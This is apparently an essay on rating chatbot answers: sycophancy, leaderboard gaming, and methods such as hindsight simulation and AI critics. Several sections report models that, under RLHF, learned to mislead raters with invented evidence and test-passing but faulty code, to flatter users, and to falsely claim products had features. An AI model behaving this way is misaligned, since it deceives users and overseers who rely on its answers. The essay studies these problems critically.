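Prolific used the content of the conversations to predict which answer each person would choose, but its accuracy never got much above 66%. Adding a language model that read both answers and the rater's own past reasoning improved accuracy by only about one point. Prolific doesn't know whether the votes it failed to predict reflect inconsistency or real preferences that its measurements don't capture, because it has not yet asked people to judge the same conversations twice.

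The paper reports that one underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in people's five ratings of each pair, and describes the match with the 66% accuracy in picking winners as unlikely to be a coincidence. It may well be one, because the two percentages are on different scales. A predictor that knew nothing would explain 0% of the variation but still pick the winner half the time.

The 1% figure for demographics mentioned earlier matches Prolific's headline, but in the study it refers to how much raters wrote in their optional comments. Age, country, education and ethnicity were also almost unrelated to how people weighed the different qualities of an answer. Small differences can still add up across a group, and some models ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other. But if praise sways people of every background to much the same degree, it will sway a more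 representative panel too.

### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of raters scored the answers for quality, a second marked errors, and a third judged how assertive the answers were. The researchers also checked some of the answers for errors themselves.

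Raters missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may sound more assertive.

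Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the two models differed in other ways. All the models in the study are now several generations old.

Newer evidence shows the same pattern, but the effect is small. In Prolific's data, an answer whose confidence better matched the evidence was less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91 within models, or a 48% chance in an otherwise even contest. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Ulmer and colleagues (2025), who found that models tend to put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty. Training on people's votes could produce that tendency, but the finding doesn't show that it did.

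People don't always dislike uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could increase people's trust, satisfaction and task accuracy. The difference may arise because a person who has to act on an answer benefits from knowing when to doubt it, while a person comparing two answers only has to decide which reads better. OpenAI's advice to reward humility may also have pushed its raters towards hedged answers.

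### Length and style control

The evidence that people favour long answers comes mainly from Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Arena calculates each model's score by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds terms for length and formatting to the model:

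$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

Here s is a model's score with style held equal, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ measures how much each difference affects the vote. For length, the difference is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

which treats 20 extra words as important when the answers have 20 and 40 words (a difference of 0.33) but not when they have 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS then put all the differences on a common scale. The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. One unit of extra length on that scale turns an even contest into a 56% chance of winning.

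Some models' ranks changed a lot when LMSYS removed these effects. Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, found a similar coefficient for length (0.238). It also found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may win because they contain more information. An answer that explains its reasoning is both longer and better, so style control would remove some real quality along with the padding. Only an experiment that changes length alone could separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

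Prolific's finding that length doesn't help is hard to reconcile with these figures, since both analyses adjust for each model's overall strength. LMArena's voters are volunteers and its figures are from 2024 and 2025, while Prolific recruited its raters and collected votes until June 2026. People may have tired of long answers as models wrote more of them, or the two groups may want different things. Reward models can also score long answers higher than their raters would, as they did with summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' work, so a chatbot that writes long answers doesn't prove that people like them.

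Style control, like the penalty for agreement, only subtracts the effect of features that someone has thought to measure. A developer can still raise a model's style-controlled score by adding praise or enthusiasm to its answers, unless the leaderboard controls for those as well.

### The Llama 4 submission

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had released a different version to the public.

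LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In these, the experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, says that the model answered a question about the time with bold text, emojis and paragraphs of flattery. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). AiNews reported that when LMArena tested the public version, it did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

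Whether the experimental version was better depends on how you define "better". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes a reader of the published contests who found the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad". Someone who treats votes as evidence of quality can conclude that the voters were wrong, but someone who defines quality as the average vote has to accept that Meta had built one of the best chatbots in the world, and can object only that the company didn't release it. LMArena leaned towards the second view when it defended its practice of testing models before release. It called the practice "a positive thing" when it helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences.

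Meta had also tested 27 versions in private in the run-up to the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The paper showed that choosing the best-scoring version inflates the published score. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and the error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high through luck alone. If the versions differ in how much they flatter, the developer will also tend to pick a flattering one.

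Singh and colleagues also tested how much a model benefits from access to the leaderboard's data. As they raised that data's share of the model's training data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have learned to answer this kind of prompt better, or to write in the style that wins, and the win rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Singh and colleagues disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

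Surge AI accuses the large AI labs of tuning their models' formatting, length and flattery to win votes. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's pursuit of a high LMArena score was a major cause of its problems with sycophancy in 2025, the year of the GPT-4o update.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena has since changed its rules. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score for a model before its release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Developers may still test several versions privately, but the resulting scores remain preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes correct for a version that scored well by luck, but not for one that the developer chose because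 voters like being flattered.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two more biases, found in May 2026 in votes from a new kind of contest that begins mid-conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. Other leaderboards use the same method. One of them, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

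Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists two further changes in July. One was a ranking produced by reward models based on millions of past votes. Anyone who optimises for it can exploit the reward models' own errors as well as the voters' biases. The other was a ranking that takes account of factual accuracy as well as preference. A confident falsehood that wins votes should count against a model in this ranking, provided that whoever checks the facts is less swayed by confidence than Hosking and colleagues' raters were.

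## Outputs that people approve at first and reject later

Someone who votes for a confident answer may change their mind after learning it was wrong. A developer who trains a model on those first votes gets more answers that are confident but wrong.

People can turn against an output for at least three reasons. They may have lacked the time or skill to judge it, like a reader who skims a legal argument and misses a gap in it. The output may have consequences that appear later, as when someone welcomes a chatbot's encouragement to resign but regrets it after months without work. Or the appeal may fade with repetition, as with a joke that is funny the first time but tiresome when a chatbot makes it every morning. A careful second reading would reveal the gap in the legal argument, but it wouldn't show how the job search will go or that the joke will become tiresome.

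The most direct test is to have the same people rate the same output twice, before and after they learn more. Few studies do this. Most compare first reactions with an answer key or a measure of harm, so we have to infer what the raters would have said later.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, a new way of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

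The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company weighed the favourable results against the testers' unease and decided to release the update.

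The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and why it went ahead, but it is much less sure why the model became sycophantic. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the shift larger. It calls this an early assessment, and it does not report retraining the model without those ratings to see whether the sycophancy went away. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally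 does.

The explanation is plausible, because training makes flattery more common when flattering answers tend to get higher scores, and a change of weights can decide which answers do. Suppose a frank answer beats a flattering one by 0.5 on the primary signal and loses to it by 1 on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.3 overall. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. If the starting model was equally likely to write either, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would move the odds from 20 to 1 in favour of the frank answer to nearly 3 to 1 in favour of the flattering one. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

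OpenAI's account does not show that anyone changed their mind about the update. The people who liked it in the A/B test and the people who objected after the launch may have been different people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If 60% of them preferred the new version and 40% disliked it, the test would have looked like a success even though 200 million people disliked the update.

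OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That suggests delayed consequences or fading appeal, but the problem was clear within three days of the launch, which left little time for either. It seems at least as likely that many people disliked the flattery immediately and that the test averages hid their reaction. Testers, who had more practice and more time, were also uneasy before the launch, so they had noticed something that the clicks did not record.

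### When raters lack the time or skill to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people with limited time could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. To determine the correct answers, the researchers used answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit for the passage questions,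 and an average of 34 tests per problem for the programs.

The raters were competent, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. For the passages, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, many of them teachers, writers or editors. For the programs, they hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew the programming language.

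The researchers ran RLHF three times. For the passages, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with only two or three simple tests. Real people then judged the results:

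| | Passages, specialised reward model | Passages, Arena reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs that raters approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the outputs after training, but hardly any more of them were correct. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The paper's abstract reports increases in these false approvals of 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs, but these figures are percentage points. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%. With the specialised reward model, raters did worse than chance and were wrong more than half the time.

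After training, the first model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The second wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not put in less effort.

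No rater saw the same question twice, so the study did not measure whether raters changed their minds. It compared their hurried judgements with an answer key instead. This is a reasonable substitute here, because a rater who learned that a program fails nearly three quarters of its tests would presumably stop calling it correct. The models are several generations old and had only 7 billion parameters each.

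It is now disputed how far the result applies to RLHF in general. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. They estimate that in about 87% of cases the remaining text was too short to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. Under these conditions, the model could still learn to make its answers more convincing, even though it could not learn to make them correct.

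Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used the Arena reward model. They switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

They did not repeat the part with human raters or the programming experiment. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment. Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that many companies shorten texts because long ones take too much computing power. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, since people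 with little time cannot check a long document either.

The raters did make mistakes, whatever made the arguments so persuasive. But two of the three models learned to persuade in conditions where they had little chance of learning to be accurate. The passage results therefore apply best to questions that neither the model nor the reward model can check, and they don't show how common the problem is in ordinary training. The programming result has held up better, though nobody seems to have repeated it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

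More time does not help people who lack the skill to use it. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had novices fix faulty machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot was highly sycophantic, it reinforced the novices' misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did poorly. Most did not notice the sycophancy, so they had no reason to discount the chatbot's agreement.

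### When the consequences come later

Sometimes the rater has no way to tell that an output is wrong. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the example of a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on sale has it. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. After training on ratings that customers gave at the end of the conversation, it claimed that two of the televisions were 8K. The customer would leave satisfied and discover the error only at home.

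The researchers measured each customer's true utility. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. A customer whose purchase has the feature gets the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so someone who pays $2,000 when $1,500 would have been enough gets 0.75. In the television example, an honest chatbot can only disappoint the customer, whose utility is then 0, while a dishonest one can satisfy the customer but leave them with a utility of −1.

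During training, a large language model simulated the customers and supplied the ratings. Satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, so the customers would have been better off buying nothing. A chatbot would be expected to learn to lie when customers rate it before they can find out whether its claims are true, and many real requests for advice meet this condition.

Liang and colleagues also ran a study in which people rated the chatbot before and after learning how their purchase had turned out. Their satisfaction with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings dropped after they learned the outcome. This study comes closest to a direct test of any experiment in this section, because the same people judged the same conversation twice. However, the shopping was simulated, so a bad purchase had no real consequences for them.

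*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found some evidence of regret in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used a language model to look for signs that people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and found them in about 270 conversations (0.018%). In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them on, often to partners, former partners or relatives, and many quickly regretted it. Some felt that the messages had not really been their own, or that they should have trusted their intuition.

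These people changed their minds about something that mattered to them. The count is probably too low, because it includes only people who returned to the same conversation and mentioned their regret. In the same study, conversations with more potential for this kind of harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with signs of regret got a smaller share. We would expect this pattern if people approved first and regretted it later, but the study compared different conversations and did not follow the same person's rating over time.

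People may also never regret an output they approved. In another 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, with Claude's encouragement. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held the beliefs, so they would have given the same favourable rating if asked again.

### Advice that takes the user's side

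The best-known experiments on sycophantic advice raise the same difficulty. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but eleven AI models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

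The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table gives the estimated effect of support compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale:

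| | First imagined-quarrel experiment | Second imagined-quarrel experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred supportive replies to critical ones and trusted their source more, even though the supportive replies made them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. A warm tone did not significantly change the effects on people's belief that they were right or on their willingness to make amends, and neither did thinking that a human had written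 the reply. People did rate replies higher and trust them more when they thought a human had written them. Participants often described the supportive models as objective or fair.

Training on these quality ratings would make a model more supportive, but the experiments do not show that people would later reject its advice. Cheng and colleagues measured everything straight after the conversation and did not go back to ask whether anyone had apologised, lost a friend or reconsidered. Since support made people surer that they were right, it may even have made them less likely to change their minds later.

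It is also unclear how many participants should have apologised. The forum had judged the people in the imagined quarrels to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, and the critical chatbot gave disapproving replies whatever had happened. Some of its users may have become too willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they cannot separate the effect of support from the effect of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that criticism may account for much of the difference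 that Cheng and colleagues found. However, the two teams measured different things, and Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as support. If so, a comparison with a neutral chatbot makes the effect of support look smaller than it is.

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for effects that build up over time, by randomly assigning 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers think they found human company less satisfying by comparison,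 because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

The difference is small and was not one of the study's main outcomes. If it is real, it is a harm that would not show up in any rating of a single conversation, and the users may not connect it with the chatbot. They continued to rate the sycophantic conversations as more helpful than the neutral ones.

### When the appeal wears off

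Even if an output is harmless and the rater fully understands it, one rating may not reliably predict how they will feel about the hundredth output like it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the least relationship-seeking version was formal and impersonal.

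After each conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. The warm versions' ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold versions' ratings rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold versions. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both and changed little over the month.

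Kirk and colleagues conclude that brief ratings, which developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. The results support that, but they don't show people rejecting what they first approved. The warm versions were still ahead after a month, so a developer would have made the same choice on the last day as on the first. The trial also tested warmth, which doesn't require agreeing with everything the user says.

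The appeal of agreement may fade more slowly than the appeal of warmth, or not at all. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one. Their other ratings stayed level or fell slightly. This trial was shorter than the one by Kirk and colleagues, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because at the rate Kirk and colleagues measured, the warm chatbots would have lost about a third of their lead by the twelfth session. Jokes and invented anecdotes may become repetitive, while each new problem gives a sycophantic chatbot something new to agree with.

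In both trials the same people rated many conversations, each just after it ended, and neither team asked them to rate an early one again. A falling score could therefore mean that people had come to think less of the chatbot's manner, or just that the later conversations were duller.

People may also choose agreement when they can see the alternatives. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

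A developer might hope to avoid these problems by tracking whether people come back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives some support for this. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how often users would give an answer a "Love" reaction, and found that these reactions correlated with long-term use of the product. Immediate approval can therefore carry some information about later behaviour, but the researchers warn that relying on this reward model alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

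People can also return to a chatbot without approving of it. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much each participant liked the chatbot and how sad they felt when conversations ended, which they took as a sign of wanting more. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern was more common with the warm versions, affecting roughly one extra person in every 23. A developer who looked only at return visits could easily have counted these people as satisfied.

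## Asking for considered judgements instead of first reactions

A developer can't learn from a thumbs-up or a return visit what someone would think of an output after considering it properly. The developer could ask for that considered judgement and train on it, but someone would then have to decide what counts as proper consideration. Philosophers were working on that problem long before chatbots existed.

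### What people would want if they knew more

The informed-preference view holds that what is good for a person is what they would want if they had all the relevant information and reasoned well. The philosopher Peter Railton gives a version of this view in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with complete knowledge of his body, psychology and situation, and no lapses in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

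Railton asks what the idealised person would want for the actual one, because the two may need different things. Lonnie-Plus already knows everything, so he needs no more information, but he may well want Lonnie to have some. Similarly, an expert version of a novice programmer might prefer a one-line answer for himself but choose the long explanation for the novice.

For Railton, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and the imaginary adviser only recognises this. A considered rating would then be evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on the rating, but only a fact about what is good for the rater. Railton accepts that some people may have an interest in things that others find repulsive. The landlord in the earlier example could reflect for a week and still want the letter that frightens his tenant.

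Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to all of humanity when asking what a superintelligent AI should aim for. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

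On Yudkowsky's view, someone's wish to be a different sort of person can count against an answer even when no new fact about the answer would change their rating. For example, they may enjoy a chatbot's flattery, know that it is flattery, and wish they didn't enjoy it.

Yudkowsky was wary of extrapolating too far, and described three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread means that nobody can predict what the person would end up wanting. Muddle means that the person's wants conflict, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He thought that an ordinary human helper should extrapolate only as far as a friend would readily agree, and should defer to a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees.

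By this standard, a developer can safely correct a customer's belief that a television has 8K resolution, since any customer would accept the correction. It is much harder to justify overriding a reader's taste on the grounds that ten years of study would have changed it.

### Why reflection may not give one answer

People may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they learn things. Suppose a reader will read a hundred thrillers and a hundred literary novels. If she starts with the thrillers, she may come to love a fast plot and find the novels slow, but if she starts with the novels, she may find the thrillers full of clichés. After reading the same two hundred books, she may rate a new story differently depending on which kind she read first.

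Railton saw this difficulty and replied that we can often say how one new fact would change what a person wants, and that we could reach complete knowledge through a series of such small changes. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the end result, which is a big assumption. The order probably doesn't matter for plain factual mistakes. The customer will be annoyed about the television whether they learn its resolution before or after its price. The objection is stronger for taste and values, because an early experience can change how a person judges later ones.

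The idealised person may also want very different things from the actual person. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, reports her premise that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Becoming fully informed might change someone's motives so much that this connection is lost. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are already among their motives, so an informed self who starts from those ideals can still advise on what kind of person to be. That seems right for someone who wants to become a better reader, but it doesn't help much with someone who just wants a thriller for the train.

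The forum post *Against utilitarianism* summarises a further problem, which the philosopher David Sobel raised in 1994. To compare several possible lives, an ideal judge might have to live each of them. A judge who remembers the earlier lives will not experience the next one as a person without those memories would, while a judge who forgets each life may give contradictory verdicts. Raters have this problem on a small scale. Someone who has heard a chatbot repeat the same joke a hundred times can't judge it as a newcomer would, and the newcomer can't tell whether it will still be funny after many repetitions. The post replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, and that no moral theory could meet that demand.

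A fallible judge is good enough if considered ratings are evidence of quality, but if they define quality, it is unclear what the judge could be wrong about. A comment on the post quotes a related point that the philosopher David Enoch made in 2005. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, someone who defines "better" as the verdict on reflection needs a reason other than accuracy to prefer an hour's thought to a minute's, or a calm mood to an angry one.

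The raters could choose the conditions for a considered judgement themselves, but they may disagree about those too. Requiring "full information" doesn't settle the matter either, because the way someone presents the information can change the judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

Developers cannot consult Lonnie-Plus, but each practical method supplies one thing that a hurried rater lacks: knowledge of the consequences, help with checking, other people's reasons, or an explicit standard.

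### Ratings given after the consequences

The simplest way to find out whether advice was good is to ask people again later. This is slow, and it may mean exposing people to bad advice to collect their feedback. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy a television. A separate language model, the world model, then simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The customer judges the conversation after learning the outcome.

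The method is meant to separate the consequences from what the chatbot says about them. The developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so if the chatbot lies about the resolution, the simulated resolution doesn't change.

The researchers trained on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. They then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 real people, with 100 using each. Participants rated their chatbot on a five-point scale, learned whether what they had bought met their requirements, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product.

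| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, even though one chatbot's customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. A developer could have learned little from those ratings.

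This is good evidence for the method in cases where a purchase either meets a requirement or doesn't. But participants who bought nothing received no further information, so if a chatbot wrongly talked someone out of a suitable television, that person's second rating would not reflect the mistake. The researchers also tried giving simulated customers much fuller information during training, which would be harder to do with real customers.

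How far ahead must the simulation look? Liang and colleagues show that if raters see N steps of consequences, the resulting error in comparing two chatbots is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest values that one step can have, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If values run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the error could be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps but only about 0.05 after 50. The bound shrinks quickly because a γ of 0.9 gives distant consequences little weight. With γ at 0.99, the bound would still be about 60 after 50 steps.

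The new proxy is the simulated future. When the researchers replaced their 70-billion-parameter world model with the 7-billion-parameter model they were training, true utility in one simulated test fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 produced by immediate ratings. A less accurate simulator can still help a lot, at least when it only has to get a product's features right. Simulating what happens to someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice would be far harder, and the researchers accept that long chains of cause and effect may need a different kind of simulation.

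They argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, because its words don't affect them. But it can still exploit those errors. If the world model wrongly predicts that a herbal remedy cures insomnia, a chatbot that persuades people to take the remedy will get high hindsight ratings, and stronger optimisation will make it recommend the remedy more often.

Luck is another source of error. If sound advice works out 80% of the time, one rater in five will see it fail and may mark it down. A simulator can at least easily show raters several possible outcomes of the same decision, when in reality only one would happen.

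### Raters with an AI critic

An AI critic might help a rater who could never tell on their own, even with hindsight, whether a proof is valid. The critic lists possible faults in an answer and where each one is, and the rater checks the list before giving a verdict. Checking a suspected bug on line 40, for example, is easier than finding it in 200 lines of code.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write such critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had planted to mislead the reader. The researchers also found signs that even large models can detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques.

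In the programming experiment described in the previous section, raters approved 48% of the wrong programs after RLHF. If a critic found the bug in three-quarters of the programs that fooled them, and the raters confirmed it each time, they would approve only 12%. But a developer who trains on the new verdicts will reward programs whose bugs escape both the rater and the critic. Those programs will become more common, and the 12% may rise again. A critic built from the same model that writes the programs is especially likely to miss the same bugs.

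Raters may also trust the critic too much. If the critic confidently objects to a correct program, a tired rater may reject the program without checking. And if the developer trains the critic on how useful raters find its comments, it can learn to write convincing criticism of faults that don't exist, for the same reason that chatbots learn to write convincing answers. Planting known errors is a better test, because the critic then gets credit for finding real faults. But planted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes by itself, and the method doesn't work where quality is a matter of taste, as it can be with a poem.

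The method requires a second model and some extra reading time. It is most useful when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm.

### Discussion before rating

People can also improve one another's judgements. Yudkowsky included growing up "farther together" in his definition because he thought people's views develop through contact with others, and it would be wrong to extrapolate what each would think alone in a padded cell. A rating project could do something similar on a small scale by having five raters judge an answer separately, discuss their reasons, and then rate it again in private. One of them may have noticed an error the others missed, or may know how the advice would sound to someone newly bereaved.

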